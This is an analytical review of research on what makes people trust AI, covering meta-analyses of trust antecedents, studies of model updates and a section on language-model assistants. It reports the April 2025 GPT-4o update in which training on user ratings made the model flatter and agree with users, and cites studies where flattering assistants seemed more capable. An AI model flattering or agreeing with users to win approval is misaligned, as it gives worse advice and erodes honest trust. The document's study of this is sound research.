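Yu collected these 120 studies for a doctoral thesis at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They come from 104 articles and include 592 effects. Yu labelled the AI in each study as robotic, virtual or embedded, the three forms that Glikson and Woolley had proposed. If people trust robots and software for different reasons, the pooled effects should differ between these groups.

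### The search and its gaps

Yu searched seven databases for articles published by April 2023 that combined "trust" with terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "expert system" and "intelligent agent". The search produced 1,191 records, of which 236 concerned individuals' trust in AI. Yu excluded more than half of those, including 67 that didn't report enough statistics to calculate a correlation. Two people independently coded 30% of the remaining articles and agreed well, with an average kappa of .88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They then divided the rest between them.

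The search terms did not include "robot", so a study of a care robot entered the collection only if it also used a term such as "artificial intelligence". The collection therefore probably underrepresents robots. It may also include some conventional automation, because "expert system" was a search term. Expert systems usually run on if-then rules, and Yu's definition of AI excludes rule-based algorithms.

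### Which factors go with trust in AI

These are the main results, corrected for measurement error:

| Antecedent | Category | Studies | ρ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward technology | Human | 8 | .65 | .37 to .93 |
| Social influence | Context | 9 | .57 | .49 to .65 |
| Information quality | Machine | 23 | .37 | .26 to .48 |
| Anthropomorphism | Machine | 27 | .32 | .22 to .42 |
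| Interaction quality | Machine | 11 | .31 | .10 to .53 |
| Transparency | Machine | 66 | .26 | .21 to .31 |
| Attitude toward AI | Human | 20 | .25 | .13 to .36 |
| Propensity to trust | Human | 12 | .25 | .09 to .41 |
| Performance | Machine | 68 | .24 | .18 to .30 |
| Experience with AI | Human | 24 | .20 | .09 to .31 |
| Age | Human | 22 | −.01 | −.07 to .04 |

Social influence is a person's belief that people who matter to them think they should use the AI. Attitude toward technology includes an affinity for technology and a readiness to try new things.

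When antecedents are averaged by category, machine factors correlate more strongly with trust in AI than human factors do, as they did for robots and conventional automation. Weighting each of Yu's antecedents by its number of studies gives an average correlation of about .28 for the five machine factors and .15 for the 16 human factors. The corresponding correlations were .24 and .09 for robots in 2011, and .41 and .16 for automation in 2016. A human factor and a contextual one lead this table, and performance is near the bottom, but the table lists single antecedents, whereas the earlier teams averaged whole categories and found that machine factors came first.

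(The averages are rough. Some studies count several times, the signs for age and gender are arbitrary, and only Yu's figures include the correction for measurement error. Context can't join the comparison because social influence is its only antecedent in the calculation with enough studies.)

The top result is also less certain than its rank implies. People's attitude toward technology in general predicted their trust in AI much better than their attitude toward AI did, which is odd. The 80% credibility interval for attitude toward technology, which estimates how the true correlation varies between settings, runs from .18 to 1.11. No correlation can exceed 1, so the results of the eight studies evidently vary too much to support a precise figure.

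Transparency is one of the most studied antecedents in the collection, with 66 studies. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies, published from 2017 to 2024, on the closely related question of whether people trust AI more when it can explain its decisions. The correlation was about .20 (confidence interval .17 to .22). This is close to Yu's uncorrected .25 for transparency, although the two collections may share some studies.

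Explanations therefore seem to help a little on average. The studies Atf and Lewis analysed vary enough that the true correlation in a given setting could be anywhere from about .01 to .38. They report that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through methods such as interviews and observation, but they don't explain how these methods yielded correlations. They didn't compare robots with software, so we can't tell from their result whether explanations matter more for one than the other.

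### Perceived ability and performance

People's trust in an AI correlates at .70 with how able they think it is, almost three times the correlation for performance. Yu coded perceived ability separately from performance, as one part of trustworthiness, along with perceived benevolence (.27) and integrity (.20).

The gap mostly reflects what the studies measured. Perceived ability is a participant's own opinion, and people who trust an AI for any reason may also rate it as more capable. Performance includes some opinions, such as how useful people find the system, but also differences that experimenters created, for example by giving one group more accurate advice than another.

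Even if performance affected trust only by changing people's opinion of the AI's ability, its correlation with trust would be smaller. In a simple chain of this kind, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the two links:

correlation of performance with trust = correlation of performance with perceived ability × correlation of perceived ability with trust

.34 × .70 = .24

A correlation of .34 between performance and perceived ability would therefore reconcile the two results. A link this modest is plausible, since people can't easily tell an aid that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time after a few tries. A designer who saw only the .70 might expect better performance to raise trust much more than it does.

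The type of study also changes the results. The table gives ρ, with the number of studies in parentheses:

| Antecedent | Correlational studies | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | .47 (5) | .25 (61) |
| Experience with AI | .47 (5) | .09 (19) |
| Interaction quality | .42 (6) | .09 (5) |
| Performance | .36 (38) | .15 (29) |

Performance is the weakest of the four causes in correlational studies but the second strongest in experiments. Two teams could therefore rank the same causes differently for the same machines if one pooled mainly surveys and the other mainly experiments.

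This also complicates the comparison with robots, for which performance had a correlation with trust of .34 in surveys and .33 in experiments. The correlation for AI matches this in surveys but is less than half as large in experiments. But the experimental figure for robots comes from only two studies, one of which varied the robot's speed rather than its reliability.

The evidence on the performance gap is contradictory. The confidence intervals, .25 to .47 for correlational studies and .09 to .20 for experiments, don't overlap, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. But when Yu tested the difference with a regression, it was not significant (F = 0.27, where significance requires about 4). Yu doesn't explain the conflict. It may arise because the averages give more weight to studies with more participants, while a regression of this type usually weights studies more equally.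 A few large surveys could then account for much of the gap.

### Robotic, virtual and embedded AI

Yu reports differences between the forms of AI for only three antecedents, all of them human factors:

| Antecedent | Robotic | Virtual | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward AI | .77 (3 studies, 213 people) | .28 (8 studies, 3,644 people) | .12 (8 studies, 2,672 people) |
| Experience with AI | no studies | .39 (6 studies, 2,451 people) | .09 (17 studies, 4,075 people) |
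| Age | no studies | .15 (3 studies, 1,024 people) | −.06 (15 studies, 3,560 people) |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that people who like AI are especially likely to trust a robot that uses it, while their general opinion of AI makes little difference to their trust in embedded software. Experience with AI is more strongly associated with trust in virtual characters than with trust in embedded systems. Older people trust virtual AI slightly more than younger people do, and embedded AI slightly less.

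Performance and anthropomorphism are missing from this list, so the results don't support Glikson and Woolley's prediction that low reliability harms trust in embedded AI more than trust in robots. They are at most weak evidence against it, because the thesis shows only the comparisons with a meaningful difference and doesn't give the number of robotic studies behind the others.

Only the robotic figure, .77, concerns robots. Its confidence interval runs from .30 to 1.23, again beyond the largest possible correlation. The interval is wide because it comes from only three studies, so the standard error is multiplied by 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. Still, the published intervals imply that the gap of .65 between robotic and embedded AI has an interval from about .26 to 1.04. Chance differences among three studies would rarely produce a gap that large.

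The three studies may still have measured something different from the rest. In Yu's coding, "attitude toward AI" covers everything from seeing AI as a threat to trusting AI in general. If the robot studies measured general trust and the software studies measured perceived threat, the robot studies would show a much higher correlation regardless of the type of machine, because trust in AI in general is nearly the same attitude as trust in one AI.

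The result for experience could come entirely from study design. Experience correlates with trust at .47 in correlational studies and at .09 in experiments. Suppose these two figures hold for every form of AI. The virtual group would then reach its .39 if correlational studies supplied 79% of its participants:

.79 × .47 + .21 × .09 = .39

That would be about 1,940 people, and the correlational studies of experience have 2,073 in total. Almost all the embedded studies would then be experiments, with an expected average of about .10, close to the actual .09. Study design could therefore explain the whole difference between virtual and embedded AI, if researchers mostly ran surveys about virtual AI and experiments on embedded AI. This is plausible, since it is easy to survey people about a chatbot or voice assistant that they already use. Yu doesn't report how form and design overlap, so form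 may instead explain the apparent effect of design.

The result for age is the weakest. The difference is .21, with an interval from about −.08 to .50. One study of 720 people, by Oksanen and colleagues, also strongly affects the overall average for age, which falls from −.01 to −.05 without it. Those two averages imply a correlation of roughly .27 in that study. If it is one of the three virtual studies, it supplies 70% of their participants, and the other two would average around −.1, which is no higher than the figure for embedded AI.

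Yu also ran many tests of this kind. The thesis reports 16 differences across four features of the studies (form, design, setting and how researchers measured trust) and omits the comparisons that found none. If 15 antecedents had enough data for a test of form, and form made no difference to any of them, the chance of at least one significant result would be 54%. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to about .003. Attitude toward AI would still be significant (p < .001), but experience (p ≈ .007) and age (p ≈ .025) would not.

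### Preferring AI to a person

Yu cites *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) in support of the embodiment result. The paper covers 442 effects from a larger set of 163 studies that compared AI with a human. Qin, Zhou and colleagues coded each AI as either a tangible robot or an intangible algorithm. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, people's appreciation of AI was more pronounced for robots than for algorithms.

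This is a difference in the level of trust. The "algorithms" are a mixed group because the articles, which date from 2000 to 2022, include early research on automated decision aids. A gap between robots and algorithms is therefore partly a gap between robots and conventional automation.

Qin and colleagues do have a result about causes, but it involves the task rather than the machine. They expected people to prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans and the decision doesn't need to take account of the individual. These are the averages without eight outliers, where a positive d means that people preferred the AI:

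| | AI seems more capable | AI doesn't seem more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Personal treatment seems unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| Personal treatment seems necessary | −0.43 | −0.36 |

In the first row, greater capability goes with a rise of 0.74 in preference for AI. In the second row, it makes almost no difference. (The cells contain different studies, so something other than capability may explain part of the rise.)

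Differences in the tasks studied can distort comparisons between machines. If most robot studies involved personal care and most software studies involved forecasts, capability would look far more important for software, even if people judged a forecasting robot and a forecasting program in exactly the same way.

In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) examined whether people accept AI the way they accept a tool or another agent. They pooled 287 effects from 136 studies with 119,358 participants, again comparing AI with humans. People responded slightly less favorably to the AI (d = −0.15). The outcome was acceptance, which combines favorable opinions with willingness to use the system. Acceptance overlaps with trust, but it also includes using a system without trusting it much.

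For three features, Li and colleagues expected opposite effects depending on how people see AI:

| Feature | Expected effect if AI is a tool | Expected effect if AI is an agent | Estimated effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rather than specialist expertise | Positive | Negative | 0.28 |
| A price for using it | Negative | Positive | 0.37 |
| More involvement by the user | Negative | Positive | 0.05, not significant |

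The result for expertise fits the view of AI as a tool, and the result for price fits the view of AI as an agent. But only eight effects involved a price, and the estimate depended largely on a few of them, so the analysis doesn't settle which view is right. It also relies on how the researchers themselves sorted the features. Li and colleagues recommend testing directly how seeing AI as a tool or as an agent affects acceptance.

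Their clearest finding is that people accept AI more when they see it as more capable than humans (0.48). Human likeness seems to reduce acceptance (−0.38), but in Yu's data it is associated with more trust. The negative effect is uncertain because only 18 of the 287 effects involved human-like AI, and because the estimate shrinks to −0.15 and is no longer statistically significant without adjusting for the other 21 variables.

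Both results could also be true. People who find a chatbot human-like may trust it more than other users do, even if most of them would still rather deal with a person. Yu's correlation mostly concerns differences in how human-like an AI seems, while Li and colleagues compare experiments that used human-like AI with experiments that didn't.

*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of customers' responses to robots, chatbots and algorithms, comes closer to separating the forms of AI. Li and colleagues report that it includes 943 effects from 327 studies, more than any of the other collections. But it again compares these agents with human ones, so a higher average for robots would be a difference in the level of response, not in the causes of trust.

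### Publication year as a test of change

Yu tested whether the effects of 24 antecedents differed between older and newer studies, as at least some should if new generations of machines had changed what people look for. There was no significant difference for 20 of them, including performance, anthropomorphism and attitude toward AI. The effects of transparency, openness to experience, task risk and social influence varied with publication year. If none of the 24 effects had really changed, four or more significant results would occur only about 3% of the time, so some of these changes may be real.

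The thesis doesn't give their direction, perhaps because its test didn't measure one. For transparency, for example, the published F of 3.18 would give a p-value of about .08 in a test for a steady rise or fall over 66 studies. The published p-value is .013, which fits a test that treats each year as a separate group. Such a test can detect one unusual year but isn't good at detecting a gradual trend.

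A test for a steady trend would not have been very sensitive either. Around nine in ten of the articles date from 2020 to 2023, and the effects of performance vary widely between studies. With 68 such studies, the effect of performance would have to change by about .07 a year for an 80% chance of detecting the trend. That adds up to .21 from 2020 to 2023, nearly as much as the average effect of .24. Performance could therefore have become considerably more or less important without a significant result.

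The period is also too short to represent different generations of technology. It begins long after research on autopilots and alarms, and it ends before many studies of chatbots such as ChatGPT had appeared, which is why Yu left generative AI out of the analysis. A study's publication year also does not establish the age of the technology it tested, since a 2022 experiment may use a simple simulated aid that researchers could have built 20 years earlier.

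Li and colleagues found that, with the other features held constant, acceptance of AI relative to humans rose by 0.02 standard deviations per year of publication. Over ten years that comes to 0.20, more than the average reluctance of 0.15.

This doesn't conflict with Yu's result, because people could become more willing to use every kind of AI while reliability, for example, continued to affect their trust as much as before. The researchers' methods may also have changed. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analyzed two decades of experiments in *Not all AI is created equal*. They argue that consumers' resistance to AI is changing rapidly, but is also often an artifact of how researchers study it.

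## 2019 to 2026: systems whose behavior changes after people have learned to trust them

When software changes after release, a product's name may not identify the version that a study's participants used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within a year of its launch, all under the same name.

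The three-category taxonomy lists reliability as a property of the machine, and most experiments behind the rankings treat it as fixed. De Visser's and Hapsari's teams made their advisers less accurate over time, but only across the task as a whole, not on particular kinds of cases. An update can make a system better at some cases and worse at others, so that a single reliability figure no longer describes what a particular user will experience.

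### A more accurate system with worse results

In a hypothetical example, a clerk uses a program to help decide 100 insurance claims a week, of which 60 are routine and 40 are unusual. The program is right about every routine claim but only half of the unusual ones, so its overall accuracy is 80%. After a few months, the clerk has noticed the difference and now accepts the program's decisions on routine claims but decides the unusual ones alone, getting 90% of those right.

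An update then raises the program's overall accuracy to 90%. It is now right about every unusual claim but wrong about ten of the routine ones.

| | Before the update | After it, with old habits | After it, with new habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's overall accuracy | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct routine decisions (of 60) | 60, by the program | 50, by the program | 54, by the clerk |
| Correct unusual decisions (of 40) | 36, by the clerk | 36, by the clerk | 40, by the program |
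| Total correct | 96 | 86 | 94 |

Although the program improves by ten points, the results get ten points worse. Even if the clerk learns the new pattern and takes over the routine claims, again with 90% accuracy, the total is still slightly lower than it was at the start.

"Performance" here can mean at least three quantities. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Accuracy on the claims that the clerk leaves to the program falls from 100% to 83%. The new version gets right only 70, or 88%, of the 80 claims that the old version got right. A newcomer who accepts every decision has reason to trust the new version more, while the experienced clerk has reason to trust it less. A meta-analysis that pooled studies of newcomers and experienced users would average two opposite effects of the same update.

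### Experiments on updates

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate system can leave its users worse off. (The longer version is *Updates in Human-AI Teams*.) Online workers played a game in which a simulated assistant, Marvin, judged whether each of 150 objects was defective. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as failing on all blue squares.

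Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed errors, so that Marvin now failed on small blue squares but not large ones. If the update introduced new kinds of errors, they did worse than players whose Marvin never changed, because they had to relearn when it would fail.

The payments made this result more likely. A player who knows the pattern perfectly earns an average of 3.2 cents per object when the AI is 80% accurate and 3.4 cents when it is 85% accurate. Over the remaining 75 objects, the update adds 15 cents, which is less than the penalty for accepting one wrong answer. The same update might help where mistakes carry smaller penalties. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate fields such as medicine, where people may also take longer to notice new errors. A doctor who uses AI to predict whether patients will return to hospital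 within 30 days may not learn for weeks that a prediction was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining causes new errors. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. All six models improved, but they kept only 40% to 76% of their earlier versions' correct answers. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these figures may exaggerate the problem. Adding a penalty for new errors during training made updates more compatible with the old version, with little loss of accuracy up to a point. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended this method by fitting the update to each user, which makes sense because a new error does the most harm to people who trusted the system with that kind of case.

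People can also misjudge an update they watch happen. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked 280 people to correct a software agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava on a small board. After each of five rounds, the agent switched to a version that better matched the corrections, and most participants could accept or reject the change. When the new version was worse across 18 test boards, people who compared the two versions on the board they had just corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who saw a board on which the two versions' scores differed most.

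Solomon and colleagues attribute such mistakes partly to people assuming that updates help. But the agent's score on the familiar board was also misleading evidence. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the score on that board, while only 65% improved it across all the boards. Some people who accepted a harmful update had therefore probably just seen it improve the agent's score on the familiar board.

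### Uneven ability and longer use

Reliability can differ between users even when nobody updates the system. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, first in a lecture and then in a ten-day project.

| Students' own account of their trust | Rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
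|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| After the project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

All the students had the same assignment, yet 57% of those whose trust rose during the project mentioned correct code, and 54% of those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code. Three-quarters of the students said that their trust had changed, but the average rating of overall trust rose only from 3.08 to 3.15 on a five-point scale. The project was harder than the exercise in the lecture, so the study can't separate the effects of time and difficulty.

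Other research also suggests that a single rating of trust is too coarse. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. Participants came to see AI as more reliable, but their trust increasingly depended on whether the question was about reliability, data safety or the ethics of using AI for a particular purpose.

Two recent experiments were designed to follow trust more closely. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) estimate the AI's accuracy before and after every trial and choose whether to do the task themselves. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) covers 7,200 trials by 240 people across grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Such designs can test whether people track an AI's accuracy at each task or apply one general impression to all of them. For example, someone who sees an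 AI fail at grammar may expect less of it in travel planning, though the two tasks have little in common.

Field research is rarer. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time despite recognizing its flaws. Their trust seemed to depend on the system's transparency and consistency as well as its performance.

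### GPT-4o in April and August 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that users soon noticed ChatGPT agreeing with them about all kinds of things, even where an assistant would normally push back. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

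OpenAI traces the problem to training, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well on several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Before the release, automated tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce it.

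The GPT‑4o update is hard to classify under the 2011 taxonomy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes it as an attempt to improve the model's default personality, which the taxonomy lists as an attribute. But a chatbot that endorses a bad plan also gives worse advice, so the update affected performance too. Users' ratings helped cause the change, so their preferences influenced the model's behavior as well as their trust in it.

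If trust means expecting help with a goal, performance is the better category, because flattery can stop the advice from helping. The users in the small test may have been responding to the attribute instead. A brief study of trust could have made the same mistake as OpenAI's test and recorded a change for the worse as an improvement. (OpenAI published no figures on trust itself, and liking a chatbot is not the same as trusting it.)

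In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model, GPT-5. After protests it restored GPT-4o within days as an option for some users, then retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in the months between, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. If a researcher asks such a user how much they trust GPT-4o, the answer may reflect experience with two models.

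Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, compared Reddit posts from before and after major releases. Around the release of GPT-5, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found that some users were angry because they had learned GPT-4o's quirks and built their work around them, and that effort was now wasted.

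However, only about 13% of the 1,482 protest posts that Lai analyzed expressed practical dependence of this kind, while 27% expressed emotional attachment. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model. The posts came from 381 accounts and used a protest hashtag, so they don't show how most users felt. The backlash is good evidence that replacing a model can upset people who rely on it, but weak evidence about how much their trust depended on knowing when the model would be right.

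### Trust as a process

Erin Chiou and John Lee (of Lee and See) argued in 2021 that researchers should study trusting as a process in which people and machines adjust to each other. They considered getting trust to the right level too narrow a goal and argued that designers should aim for responsivity. *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a follow-up they wrote with Jessica Lee, defines responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations.

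Chiou and Lee start from the kind of work that trust researchers have usually studied, in which a person supervises a machine with a well-defined task. Giving that person better information about how the machine performs often helps. But in open-ended work, nobody can foresee every situation, more information can overwhelm people, and goals may conflict. They therefore expect that information alone won't make cooperation succeed in the long run.

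They propose five working criteria: ability, human-centeredness, collaboration, contextualization and prioritization. Two apply directly to updates. A machine should warn people in time when it can't do a task as well as they expect (ability), and it should monitor changes in its own capabilities (contextualization). The clerk's program would meet both criteria if it warned that it had become worse at routine claims, which its developers could discover by running both versions on old claims.

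Responsivity cannot yet replace the taxonomy. Chiou and Lee acknowledge that no specific instrument exists to measure it, though they are developing one. A poorly designed measure could also give high scores to the wrong behavior. If researchers had only asked whether a chatbot responded to users' wishes, the flattering version of GPT-4o might have scored well. The prioritization criterion partly guards against this by putting shared goals ahead of what one person wants at the moment.

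### Stability as one more factor

A simple reply to this criticism is that the taxonomy only lists causes of trust, so stability over time can be added. The 2011 scheme already includes predictability and dependability under performance, and Kahr's logistics professionals seem to have valued consistency.

Existing theory can also describe such changes. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) summarizes three concepts from Lee and See. Calibration is how well trust matches what a system can do, resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes, and specificity is how far trust depends on the particular system or situation. The clerk's trust was well calibrated and specific until the update made it out of date. Hoff and Bashir's layer of learned trust also allows for trust that forms and then becomes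 outdated in this way.

The reply is right about the list but not about the rankings. A hypothetical second clerk decides the routine claims alone, with 90% accuracy, and leaves the unusual ones to the program. This clerk makes 54 + 20 = 74 correct decisions before the update and 54 + 40 = 94 after it. The update therefore raises the second clerk's total by 20, while it lowers the first clerk's by ten. The program's stability is 88% for both, so adding stability as a machine factor can't explain why one clerk should trust the new version less and the other more.

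The explanation is the match between the program's errors and each clerk's habits. The taxonomy puts the errors under "machine" and the habits under "human", but averaging each category separately leaves out how they combine. Researchers can reduce this problem without a new theory by recording the software version, the tasks and each participant's experience with the system, and by measuring trust before and after an update.

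A system's behavior can change in this way without AI. Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, and a technician who resets an alarm's threshold can also make what its users have learned about it out of date. Online AI systems differ mainly in how fast they can change and how little notice users may get. OpenAI released the April update over two days, without announcing it, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A robot that runs on the same kind of software could change just as suddenly without looking any different.

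## 2023 to 2026: machines that talk, and the comparison with trust between people

Unlike older machines, many AI systems also talk. If people trust these systems for the same reasons they trust each other, research on trust between people should help predict which causes matter most.

*How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) pooled that research, covering 2,185 effects from 338 studies. It sorted the causes of trust into the trustee, the trustor and the context, which match the machine, human and environment categories.

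### Trust between people

| Average correlation with trust | People (2023) | Robots (2011) | Automation (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee (the person or machine) | .34 | .24 | .41 |
| Trustor | .27 | .09 | .16 |
| Context | .28 | .11 | too few to pool |

The trustee ranks first in all three columns. The trustor and the context seem to matter much more for trust between people than for trust in robots, since their correlations with trust are about three times as large between people.

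The order for people is less certain than it looks, because the averages count some measures of trust as causes of trust. One of the trustee factors is "trustworthiness", which covers ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity (r = .47). One of the trustor factors is "other trust measures" (also .47). Without these two, averaging the remaining factors by their number of studies gives .21 for the trustee, .21 for the trustor and .22 for the context. (This is approximate. With the two factors included, the same method gives .32, .24 and .22, somewhat below the published figures.)

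The sign of a single factor can determine which category ranks first. Team conflict has a correlation of −.25 with trust, which lowers the average for context. If this factor were coded as team harmony instead, the average would be .26 and context would rank first.

Only 60 of the 2,185 effects come from experiments, and just two factors had a significant effect in those experiments. People trusted someone with a good reputation more than someone with a poor one (d = 0.37, 95% interval 0.22 to 0.51). They also put more trust in people they were closer to (d = 0.22, interval 0.07 to 0.38).

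Hancock and colleagues call these two factors the most predictive, but they don't have the largest estimates. The estimate for the trustee's gender is 0.71, with a very wide interval from −1.79 to 3.22. Like the robot intervals from 2011, the published interval for reputation seems to reflect only sampling error. Using the total variance among its 17 studies widens the interval to between −0.02 and 0.76, which just includes zero. The effect of closeness is still significant after the same change, but it rests on only five studies.

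Reputation is in the trustee category and closeness is in the context category, but Hancock and colleagues explain both in terms of experience with the trustee. Reputation reflects other people's experience, while closeness reflects the trustor's own. Hoff and Bashir's learned trust would cover at least closeness.

By contrast, performance correlates about equally with trust in all three categories of the 2023 analysis. The correlation is .28 for the trustor's performance, .28 for the trustee's and .27 for the performance they share. For performance, the category therefore doesn't predict the size of the effect.

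A scheme that fits both colleagues and smoke alarms can classify the causes of trust, but it doesn't predict which ones will matter. It classifies a colleague's honesty and an alarm's false-alarm rate as properties of the trustee, but it doesn't imply that honesty should matter for colleagues and not for alarms.

The causes that matter also seem to depend on the relationship between the two people. A supervisor's personality correlates at .52 with subordinates' trust in them, while a subordinate's personality correlates at only .14 with the supervisor's trust, though the latter figure comes from only four studies. Reliability correlates with trust about equally in both directions (.57 and .58). Hancock and colleagues suggest that trust in a subordinate is currently the best guide to trust in automation, and that trust between equals will be a better guide to trust in more autonomous systems.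 If so, personality could become more important as machines move from following orders to giving advice, but nobody can infer that from the three categories.

### What language adds

Language-model assistants can hedge, flatter and agree with their users' opinions. An alarm can't, although it can signal some uncertainty, for instance by showing amber instead of red. Several recent studies tested whether hedging, flattery and agreement affect trust.

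**Expressed confidence.** In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their confidence in those decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 5.88 when the system's certainty was high and 5.63 when it was low. The difference between correct advice (5.82) and incorrect advice (5.68) was smaller. The ratings measure confidence in one's own decision rather than trust in the AI, but they suggest that people sometimes respond more to how sure a system seems than to whether it is right.

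People probably do this less when they can check the results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did.

The evidence on expressed doubt is mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted a search engine based on a language model less, and agreed less with its answers, when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. But *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which a medium level of uncertainty raised trust. Perhaps people take a little doubt as a sign of honesty but a lot as a sign of incompetence. If so, a single correlation between expressed uncertainty and trust could be close to zero even though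 the way a system expresses uncertainty affects trust.

Yazan's team also ran their own experiment, in which 407 people decided whether a fictional city should approve a budget for the risks of a flood-barrier project. Experts recommended the budget, and an assistant then argued against them. The assistant was warm with some participants, using greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question", and for some it tailored its explanations to their job, studies or hobbies.

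Neither change had a significant effect on trust. Trust in the assistant's competence averaged 5.09 out of 7 for the plain version and between 4.79 and 4.87 for the other three. With about 200 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. It could have missed a smaller one. Participants also rated the neutral assistant as fairly warm (4.49 out of 7), which left less room for extra warmth to increase trust.

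The participants' own habits predicted trust better. The more often people used chatbots, the more they trusted this one (β = .25, where β is the standardized effect after controlling for the other variables). People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly trusted its competence less (β = −.14) but were more likely to follow its advice (β = .18). Measuring trust by whether people followed the advice would therefore have given the opposite result for knowledge of AI.

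Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trusted an assistant more when it shared their opinions. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a preprint in which people saw flattering, agreeable AI tools as more intelligent and more moral. This suggests that flattery can improve people's opinion of an assistant's ability without improving its answers.

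**Fluency.** There is less evidence on whether people trust an assistant more because its writing is easy to read. In Yazan's experiment, making the answers warmer or tailoring them made them easier to read but didn't raise trust. Both changes also altered the content, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of fluency. Citations may have a similar effect to polished writing. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), they can increase trust even when they give the answer little support.

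None of these studies compares a language model with an alarm or a robot. They show that wording can affect how people respond to an assistant, but not whether accuracy matters less once a machine can talk.

### A scale for trust in language models

Researchers have also asked whether trust in language models needs its own questionnaire. In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed a six-item scale and tested it on 1,000 people in the United States, 521 of whom had used a language model.

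They found two dimensions among the users' answers. "Closeness" is emotional and includes sharing worries about one's well-being with the model. "Reliance" is meant to capture a judgment of what the model can do, and includes relying on it at work. (Unlike reliance in Lee and See's sense, this is an attitude.)

The scale's two dimensions have a correlation of .94, so people who feel close to a language model nearly always say they rely on it too. Some statistical tests favored a single dimension, and De Duro and colleagues chose two partly because earlier theory separates emotional from cognitive trust. The scale is therefore weak evidence that people trust language models in two distinct ways.

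In choosing items for the scale, the team dropped a statement that language models mostly work competently, precisely and without hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It was about equally related to both dimensions. They kept "I invest plenty of time developing and improving my prompts", which counts toward closeness. Researchers who use the scale to test whether practice at prompting increases trust will find a correlation partly because the scale counts effort at prompting as trust.

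### Sorting eight features of an assistant

The 2011 scheme put communication in the environment category, under team collaboration. That placement is reasonable for a bomb-disposal robot, but communication is most of what a chatbot does. The table below sorts eight features of a language-model assistant into the 2011 categories.

| Feature | Most natural place | Second possible place |
|---|---|---|
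| Accuracy | Machine: performance | none |
| Expressed uncertainty | Environment: communication | Machine: performance, since it helps to predict errors |
| Tone | Machine: attributes (personality) | Environment: communication |
| Memory of the user | Machine: attributes (adaptability) | Environment: shared understanding |
| Flattery | Machine: attributes (personality) | Machine: performance, since it makes advice worse |
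| The maker's reputation | Machine: attributes | Environment, since the maker is not the machine |
| A friend's recommendation | Environment | Machine: attributes, as part of its reputation |
| The user's skill at prompting | Human: ability | none |

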